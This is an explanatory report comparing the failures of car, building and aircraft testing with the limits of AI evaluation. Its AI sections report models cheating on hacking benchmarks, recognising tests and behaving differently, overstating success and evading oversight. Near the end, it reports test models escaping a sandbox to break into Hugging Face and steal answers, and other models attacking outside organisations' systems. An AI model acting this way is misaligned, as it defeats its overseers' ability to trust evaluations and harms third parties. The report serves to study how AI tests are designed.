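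But a laboratory can only test for a fault once someone suspects it. The Ohio centre could do little about the GM switch while NHTSA's defects office failed to recognise the problem. Sharing a building also does not guarantee funding for both research and enforcement. NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) contains separate requests for each, so Congress could fund plenty of crash research and still leave the defects office short of staff.

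The other reading is that separate institutions with different powers catch rare failures, and the Takata case fits it better. The laboratories that explained the ruptures specialised in propellants and explosives, and Blomquist had worked on missiles as well as airbags. Little of this expertise came from crash ratings. NHTSA demanded documents, threatened fines and pushed a reluctant company into wider recalls.

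The GM case fits neither reading well. A state trooper used some of the shared data to work out what had happened, while NHTSA had the power to investigate but did not. A few more trained people reading the reports might have saved lives, but better crash-test equipment would have made little difference.

These cases also leave out the disasters that routine tests prevented. If a test catches a dangerous part before sale, nobody holds an inquiry and there are no deaths to count. The evidence therefore cannot show that routine tests are useless against catastrophe, but it suggests that governments should not assume that setting up a test laboratory will also give them investigators. Aviation did best where the people who studied accidents could also develop new tests and the FAA could make those tests compulsory.

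| Case | What routine tests covered | Why they missed the danger | What revealed it | How long it took | Shared facilities or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata inflators | New cars; leaks; artificial ageing | The damage took years, and the ageing tests dried the propellant | Ruptures outside the recalled batches, then tests on old inflators | 11 years from the first known rupture in a car to the humidity explanation | Propellant laboratories; inflators retrieved from cars |
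| GM ignition switch | Crash protection in new cars | They did not check whether a knee could switch the car off | Owners, GM employees and a state trooper described the fault; GM finally reported it | Nearly 11 years from the first complaint to the recall | Complaints, crash investigations and data recorders, which NHTSA failed to connect |
| Aircraft seat foam | A small flame on the foam and cover | A large fire broke through the cover | Accident investigations and full-scale fire tests | 12 years from the old rule to the new one | FAA and NASA laboratories; an industrial burner; accident records |
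| Aircraft insulation film | A small flame on the film | Results varied between laboratories, and film that shrank from a flame in the open could burn in a confined space | FAA tests, then the Swissair fire | 6 years from the FAA's report to the new rule | The FAA's fire laboratory |

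## What happens when a product is built to pass the test?

Takata's inflators and GM's ignition switch passed tests that were not designed to catch their faults. A test can mislead people even when it covers the right danger, because makers know in advance what it will measure. They may improve only what it measures, or they may cheat. Some AI models can now recognise when they are being tested, although nobody designed them to.

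### Strong on one side

When IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012, it crashed only the driver-side front corner of each vehicle into a barrier, at 40 miles per hour. Over the next four years, 13 automakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good".

IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. Three would have been rated "acceptable", two "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". The front of the RAV4 caved in up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

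Some of the differences had innocent causes. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and the gaps in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V were small enough to be chance. The Buick Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The makers of the other four SUVs had probably strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. Two of them, the Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5, looked the same on both sides even with the bumper covers off, because a few extra millimetres of metal are invisible from outside.

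The best evidence that the choice of test caused the lopsided designs comes from the older moderate overlap test, which hits 40 percent of the car's front, compared with 25 percent in the small overlap test. IIHS ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Testers in countries that drive on the left run the same test on the right-hand side, so a maker that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only the left side.

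David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. Every car on the road has a driver, and many have no front passenger. This is a reasonable defence, because improving one side is better than improving neither, and nothing in the study suggests that passengers became less safe. But IIHS did not estimate how many lives the quick fixes saved, and more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. Someone who bought a RAV4 for its good rating had no reason to think that the rating applied only to the driver's side.

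IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars got a good rating, and none was rated poor or marginal for structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*. These were different cars from the SUVs in the 2016 study, so some may always have been sound on both sides. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller thought some makers had responded to that study, since many of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test.

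### Test questions in the training data

AI developers train their models on text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions with their answers. A model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. An SUV reinforced only on the driver's side does protect its driver in the IIHS crash test, but a contaminated score may not reflect any ability.

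One way to measure contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare scores. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Contamination had inflated the scores of some models, which scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed little difference, so they could do the arithmetic.

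Models that can use the internet don't need to have memorised the answers. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but did so honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. When they passed dishonestly, they had looked up published solutions or found the answer in the testing system's files.

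An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the records from Cybench, a well-known benchmark of this kind. In Kouremetis's results, about 15 percent of all runs passed by cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the rate of attempted cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more than before.

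### Volkswagen's switch

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid for the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road too, so the gap between laboratory and road emissions was avoidable in a diesel car.

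Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's air regulator then tested some of the repaired cars on the road and in the laboratory. In the laboratory it ran part of the official test over and over, which no normal test does, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen still had no convincing explanation, and it confessed in September 2015 after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without one.

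The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in a notice that month how software in the cars detected the test. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory the car sits on rollers, so its wheels turn while nobody steers. When the readings matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. At other times it weakened them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

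A 2015 study led by Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the extra pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States, none of which a doctor could have traced to a car. This kind of cheating is much harder in a crash test, because the steel is the same in the laboratory and on the road. Cheating on emissions became possible because software controlled what the tester was measuring.

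### The insulation and cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the building's exterior cladding and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. The companies were dishonest in different ways, which would take different checks to catch.

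Celotex, which made most of the insulation, changed the test. In 2014 it had a full-scale wall built and burned at the Building Research Establishment, a private laboratory once owned by the government. Someone placed fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, the wall passed, and the test report did not mention them. The inquiry found that laboratory staff were complicit.

Kingspan made a small part of the insulation. In 2005, a wall containing one version of its foam passed a full-scale test. Kingspan then changed the foam, and walls with the new version failed badly, but the company kept using the 2005 result to sell the foam for tall buildings. The result would not have justified this even for the old foam, because it applied only to the particular wall that the laboratory had burned.

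Arconic, which made the cladding panels, disclosed its test results selectively. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic knew from about 2005 that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. The inquiry found that it concealed this from the market and obtained a British certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms.

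The companies dispute parts of this. Arconic denies that it misled anyone or sold an unsafe product. Kingspan has admitted serious past failings, and Celotex says later independent tests showed that the wall it had advertised would have passed.

Government guidance made the deception easier by letting builders rely on a small-scale rating called Class 0, which measured how a surface behaved but gave little indication of how a panel with a plastic core would burn on a tower. The American foam case of the 1970s had exposed a similar weakness. In 2001 the British government had paid for large tests in which panels with plastic cores burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

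### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write a program to detect tests, but a language model can notice the same clues a person would, such as a scenario too neat to be real. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers so.

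Most evaluators measure awareness by reading a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety.) Apollo later tested newer models in six simulated settings that gave them opportunities to deceive or sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports those results and a study in which OpenAI replayed tasks its employees had given to coding models.

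Anthropic also has an investigator review each test conversation using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results.

| Source | What evaluators counted | Earlier model | Later model |
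|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Reasoning about how the test would be graded | – | GPT-5: 48% |
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Recognising a test of whether the model behaves as intended | – | GPT-5: 14% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (Apollo's tests) | Reasoning that mentions being tested | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The same, in replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
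| cheema, 2026 | A score of 6 or more in Anthropic's audit | Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tests and counting methods differ between rows. Awareness rose in all three rows that compare two models. It was far lower in replayed office work than in Apollo's invented scenarios, so more realistic tests help. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests 99.72 percent of the time.

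According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, but scored similarly on most tests of intended behaviour. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points this out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and argues that similar scores now mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. This argument holds only if models behave better when they recognise a test.

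Counts of test awareness that rely on a model's written reasoning probably miss some cases. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra wrote shorter and less revealing reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a future model could mention tests less often simply because it writes less down.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it otherwise would, the result is still sound. cheema calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in the guidelines it uses to train Claude, which say that the model may say it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

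*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests models on a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Nothing else changes between the two versions. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Fable 5.1, released earlier, cheated in 57 percent without it and 53 percent with it.

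The effect is large in the newer model and almost absent in the older one. But the result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it infer this.

Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider set of such traps, cheating about 10 percent of the time on average, against about 30 percent for the next best model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited them. If this result holds up, Fable 5.2 is a little like the RAV4, in that it improved mostly where testers usually look.

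OpenAI's replayed tasks point the other way. Among 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. Test awareness stated in the models' reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still could.

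OpenAI also has another model read the reasoning and judge whether awareness of being graded or monitored led to the behaviour. OpenAI admits that this cannot establish cause, and suggests treating tests where a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated tests. Anthropic's audit has a related limitation. cheema complains that it does not show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

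Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in one, the results overstate the danger. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds, so a model that is too quick to suspect a test could do real damage.

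For now, evaluators cannot tell how far to trust a good result. In one of Apollo's settings, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. This would normally be a very large improvement, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how much awareness of being tested the model showed and that testing lasted only three days.

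### What would have caught them?

Testers have several ways to make a test harder to game, but each of them suits a different kind of gaming.

| Remedy | One-sided SUVs | Volkswagen diesels | Kingspan's altered foam | AI that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying products anonymously | No, every copy had the weakness | No, every copy had the software | Yes, if someone tested it again | No |
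| Changing the test without notice | Yes | Yes | Only with newly bought foam | Only if the new test looks real |
| Measuring products in use | Slowly, from crash records | Yes | Only after a fire | Yes, for common failures |

NHTSA buys anonymously for its legal checks, which stops a maker from supplying a specially prepared sample. A popular AI chat leaderboard had a similar problem in April 2025, when Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which came second, and released a different version to the public. Meta had described the entry as experimental, but many people took the ranking to apply to the model they could download. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account could check whether a company sells the model it submitted.

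Changing a test without notice can cost little. IIHS could have chosen at random which side of each model to crash, without using any extra cars. A maker that strengthened only one side would then have had an even chance of being caught. The objection is fairness, as in the dispute over NHTSA's pedestrian ratings. A maker that has to declare its own car legal needs to know what the law requires. Unannounced changes are therefore better suited to ratings and spot checks than to legal minimum standards.

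Secret questions are the usual AI version of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes hacking tasks built on software flaws from the previous three months because older flaws might have appeared in the model's training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model to predict them. With only 21 questions, a score of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Secret questions also lose their secrecy with use, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's computers has to send the questions there.

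Dave and colleagues used a computer simulation to study the effect of keeping test questions secret. Six imaginary developers competed for customers over 40 rounds, with language models making decisions for the developers, their funders and the regulator. The researchers compared each developer's scores on 13 benchmarks with how well its model served the customers who most needed the abilities being tested. When all the questions became secret, the gap between the two measures narrowed on ten benchmarks but widened on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

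The gaps widened because the secret questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities. The clinical benchmark mainly measured knowledge, but its secret version gave more weight to reasoning, where the developers were stronger. Suppose a model scores 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. A test that is 65 percent knowledge gives it 67, and one that is half knowledge gives it 70:

0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 80 = 67

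0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 80 = 70

The score rises although the model is no better. Dave and colleagues built a shift in the mix of abilities into the simulation, and when they kept the mix the same, keeping the test secret had no consistent effect. They represented memorised answers only through this shift, so the simulation cannot show how much secrecy reduces memorising. It is best read as a reason to check that a secret test measures the same thing as the public one.

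None of this helps much if the model can tell that a secret question is a test. Measuring behaviour in real use avoids this problem, as it did with Volkswagen. Since September 2017 the EU has required new types of car to pass an emissions test on ordinary roads as well as in the laboratory. For AI, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. About 2 percent, or some 170 sessions, contained a severe case of a model overstating its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of a model evading oversight. The sessions came from a public collection and from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so other users' rates may differ. Measuring real use also detects such cases only after they have happened.

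OpenAI's replay method is meant to provide similar evidence before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They tried this with GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, according to the researchers' summary of the paper. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

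Of the AI remedies, replaying recorded tasks is the most promising for everyday failures, but it is weak on rare ones. The 54,218 replayed coding tasks produced no case in the worst category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the 3/n formula used earlier for aircraft failures, and assuming the monitor misses nothing, this shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 18,000. A company that gave the model a million tasks could still see 55 such cases. Replaying ordinary office work also would not show how the model responds to someone planning a biological attack, because the recorded tasks would hardly ever include such a request.

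## Which assumptions behind these tests fail for general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model would be harder to certify than a car even if it never recognised a test. Crash tests, product certification and aircraft certification rest on assumptions that mostly hold for cars, kettles and aircraft. They assume that engineers know what the product is for and that the laboratory tests the same product that people use. They also assume that harm comes from accidents and breakdowns, that testers can stage an accident without hurting anyone, and that testers can check their tests against records of past accidents. Finally, they assume that the product does not harm the public until it is on sale, and that a recall can then limit the damage.

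All six assumptions hold less well for general-purpose AI, though some were never fully true of cars or aircraft either. AI is easier to test than a car in a few respects.

### A known use

Engineers who know what a product is for can at least start to list its hazards. Euro NCAP can work out how a car is likely to crash because cars carry people along roads, and aircraft engineers begin their hazard assessment by listing what the aircraft has to do. Lists of hazards have always had gaps. UL's early engineers did not think of asbestos fibres, and nobody designing crash tests thought of a driver's knee knocking the ignition key in a GM car.

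It is much harder to write a test for a model that responds to whatever people ask than for a product with a specific use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that European law treats such models differently for this reason. The law defines a high-risk AI system mainly by its intended use, such as screening job applicants, but classifies a general-purpose model by what it can do. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can also consider test scores and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A tester can measure training calculations fairly easily, but learns almost nothing from them about which harm to look for.

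The AI Security Institute instead starts with a harmful outcome, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and maps the steps that could lead there, including the help an attacker would need from a model. This is close to a fault tree. But the institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area does not rule out useful help in another. If engineers leave a branch out of a fault tree, they underestimate the total risk, and nobody knows how many branches are missing for a general-purpose model.

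Many AI products have a narrow job, and certification suits them much better than it suits general-purpose AI. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI or other data-driven products did harm because they did not work. A Michigan system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. Testing each system on its stated task would probably have exposed both problems, because the results could be checked against right answers.

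Raji and colleagues note that US guidelines for AI in medical devices already strongly emphasize performance. But if a narrow product contains a general-purpose model, its certifier also has to check that the product does only what it was built to do. A shop's customer-service assistant may handle refunds very well and still answer questions about explosives.

### The same product in the laboratory and in use

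NHTSA buys its test cars from ordinary dealerships to test what customers drive. Carmakers have made that harder by updating cars' software over a mobile connection. An overnight update can change how a car brakes or steers itself, so a rating for driver assistance may describe software that the owner no longer has. Most of the crash rating remains valid, because an update cannot change physical structure such as the door pillars.

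Unlike a car's door pillars, an AI model can change after it is tested. Its developer can retrain it, change the standing instructions it receives with every request, or adjust its safeguards. Customers then add their own instructions and tools. The AI Security Institute lists web search, extra training on a specialist subject and the ability to read longer documents among the changes that might justify a new test.

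Outsiders can also make a model more capable without its developer doing anything. If someone publishes better software for running models as agents, every model that works with it may be able to do more the next day. E-bike conversion kits are the closest precedent among the older products, because they let owners combine parts that no laboratory has tested together.

These changes affect the most thorough tests most. The institute's deepest tests could take several weeks, while Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes in between.

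Aviation regulators already do something like this when they examine changes to an approved aircraft. The 737 MAX showed that this works only if someone recognises which changes matter. An AI developer could describe an important change as routine maintenance, much as Boeing played down MCAS.

But most AI tests are easier to repeat than crash tests. IIHS destroys a car in every test, and NHTSA usually crashes only one of each model. An AI developer can repeat thousands of questions after every change, and can ask the same question 100 times to measure how much the answers vary. Even in its early days, the AI Security Institute needed only a few days to run its quickest tests, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A regulator could reasonably require these quick tests after every significant update. Uplift studies remain slow because they need human volunteers.

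### Accidents and attackers

Crash-test programmes assume that drivers do not want to crash. The FAA's limit of one in a billion applies to failures of the aircraft, while passenger screening and locked cockpit doors deal with hijackers. Similarly, nobody thinks a five-star car should lose a star because someone can deliberately drive it into a crowd.

AI evaluators cannot leave the problem of attackers to someone else. The AI Security Institute prioritises misuse, particularly in chemistry, biology and hacking, and Brundage and colleagues want every auditing system to cover it. Unlike an accidental fault such as a loose wire in a kettle, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a model's safeguards and can tell other people about it.

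Suppose a particular phrasing defeats a model's safeguards, and ordinary users would use it by chance once in ten billion queries. Three million random test queries would have only a 0.03 percent chance of including it. If someone discovers it and posts it online, thousands of people could use it that same day, and how often the safeguards fail would then depend on how many people want to bypass them.

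Laboratories test some products against attackers. They rate safes, for example, by how long a skilled person with tools takes to open one. Experts who try to break a model's safeguards could report how many hours they needed, which would be a fair way to compare two models. But the rating would go out of date sooner than a safe's, because an attack on a model usually works on every copy until the developer blocks it, while a burglar who has opened one safe still has to work on the next.

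Kierans and colleagues draw other precedents from law. A nuclear plant's operator remains liable for harm done by intruders if its security was inadequate, and they describe a duty on software developers to keep monitoring their products and patching flaws. Duties like these address misuse better than a one-time certificate does, because developers have to keep meeting them as attackers learn.

### Staging the harm

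A crash-test dummy lets a laboratory reproduce a deadly collision without killing anyone. The dummy only stands in for a person, but researchers could check the test results against road deaths, and cars with poor scores were more dangerous.

Evaluators can't responsibly test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon by letting the novice make one. The AI Security Institute instead uses proxies, such as harmless tasks that require similar skills, and says evaluators must then show that each proxy is a good one. Experts can judge whether the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one, but they can't check that judgment by running the dangerous task. The plastics industry relied on a small flame as a proxy for a burning room, and regulators discovered that this was a mistake only because people could compare the small flame with large fires.

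Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and developers have concentrated their training. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

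METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A high score on tasks that a computer can mark may exaggerate how much a model would help someone plan a real attack, because planning one involves many decisions that no computer can mark. But if models get better at open-ended work, automated tests may be slow to detect the improvement.

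Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even checkable abilities are getting harder to measure. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America, and the update adds tasks that take people far longer.

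To know how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. If three people each attempt ten tasks of 30 hours, they need 900 hours of skilled work. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be eight times longer in a year:

2^(12 / 4) = 8

Repeating the exercise with tasks eight times as long would take 7,200 hours, or about a year of full-time work for four people, and models would have advanced again by then.

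The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Crash testers, by contrast, can calculate exactly how much more energy a car has at 40 miles per hour than at 35.

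Crash tests have also become too easy. When nearly every car earned five stars, Euro NCAP made its test harder, and METR has similarly added longer tasks to its AI tests. Sharing the cost of developing harder tests would help. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools with built-in checks of formal reasoning. Taylor runs an AI company and previously set up the US government's AI testing centre. These tools would work best for tasks with provable answers, which evaluators can already measure fairly well, and would help less with open-ended tasks.

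### A record of past failures

Kahane could check crash tests against deaths because the United States had recorded every fatal road crash for years. Records of everyday AI failures are much less complete. Raji and colleagues drew their cases from a list of more than 800 that journalism professionals had helped to compile. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by AI.

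These lists contain the failures that someone noticed and reported. They do not include how many people used each product without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. GM's ignition switch defect shows how this kind of evidence can mislead, since the Cobalt looked ordinary when NHTSA counted complaints and much worse when it counted deaths. Dave and colleagues point out that aviation has compulsory disclosure and incident reporting, which provide information that companies have little private incentive to share.

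The worst harms have not occurred, so evaluators cannot check their tests for them against real cases. They can still learn from near misses. The two 787 battery failures killed nobody, but they were enough to show that Boeing's prediction was badly wrong. Evaluators could learn as much from incidents in which an AI model gives someone part of a dangerous procedure, or gets past a restriction without doing damage, if developers had to report them.

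### Three million queries without a failure

An evaluator who has no record of past failures can send a model a very large number of queries and count the failures. If there are none, the 3/n formula used earlier for aircraft failures gives an approximate upper limit on the model's failure rate.

| Random queries without a failure | Failure rate they support, with 95 percent confidence | Failures still possible in a billion queries |
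|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1 million |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | Up to 1,000 |
| 3 billion | Below 1 in a billion | Up to 1 |

The last column gives the average number of failures if the true rate is right at the limit. Even after three million queries without a failure, a billion more could produce 1,000 failures. That would be an excellent record if the failures were rude replies, but a disaster if each one were a usable set of instructions for a biological weapon.

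The formula also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what users will ask, that the graders miss nothing and that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. It gives no assurance about attacks, because attackers don't choose their queries at random.

Some researchers have tried to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made use of the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. An evaluator can therefore calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. The researchers did this for a sample of queries, looked at the ones with the highest probabilities, and extrapolated to much larger numbers of queries. The highest probability tends to follow a pattern:

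−ln(p) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here p is the highest probability among n queries, and C and k are numbers fitted to the sample. In an invented example, −ln(p) is 16 for 1,000 queries and halves each time n increases tenfold.

| Queries | −ln(p) | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 million | 2 | 1 in 7 |

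An evaluator who tried 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But a million queries from the public would include at least one that would probably produce a harmful answer if repeated a few times.

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict the emergence of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis as the number of queries grew by up to a thousandfold. This improves on counting failures, but it extends a test of 1,000 queries only to a million, far short of a billion. OpenAI's replay method usually predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour, but an evaluator of a very rare danger also needs to know its rate.

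Extrapolating a trend carries the risk that Butler and Finelli identified in aircraft software. Researchers fit the trend to what they can measure and then rely on it beyond that range. The sample also has to resemble later use. If people begin asking about a new subject, or an attacker finds a type of query that the sample didn't include, the forecast no longer applies.

For decades, aviation regulators have approved flight software that nobody can test exhaustively, relying partly on evidence about how engineers built it. Kierans and colleagues recommend the industry standard DO-178C as a model for AI because it requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. They add that this requirement has not stifled innovation in aviation.

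An engineer can trace a requirement for flight software to the code that carries it out and then check that code. An AI model has no particular passage to inspect for the rule that it must not help build a weapon, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. AI developers could keep better records of their training data, tests and decisions, but these would not give the same assurance as tracing a requirement to code.

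Aircraft designers also design aircraft to survive a software failure, and AI developers can borrow this approach more directly. A company can let an AI agent read customer records without letting it delete them, or require a person to approve every payment. It can also have a second model monitor the first. As with two flight computers in one bay, the second model helps only when it doesn't fail along with the first. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as happened with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

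### Harm before approval

A dangerous car can hurt the public only once it is on the road, and its maker can then recall it. Recalls are slow, as Takata's airbags showed. AI developers that run their models on their own computers can withdraw a model or block a harmful use for every customer within hours.

That advantage disappears if the developer lets people download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. People can copy them, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. The developer has no list of owners to contact and cannot switch off the copies. A thorough test before release therefore matters more for a downloadable model than for one the developer hosts. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and argue that society needs to get better at withstanding misuse.

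Testing a model before release does not prevent harm that the model does during the test. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and had reduced some of their usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

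One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator who examined only models awaiting release would not have seen it.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, affecting three organisations in total. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover it until July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

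Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the test machines connected. The models' instructions said the machines were offline, and the models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but cautions that three isolated incidents do not amount to an experiment.

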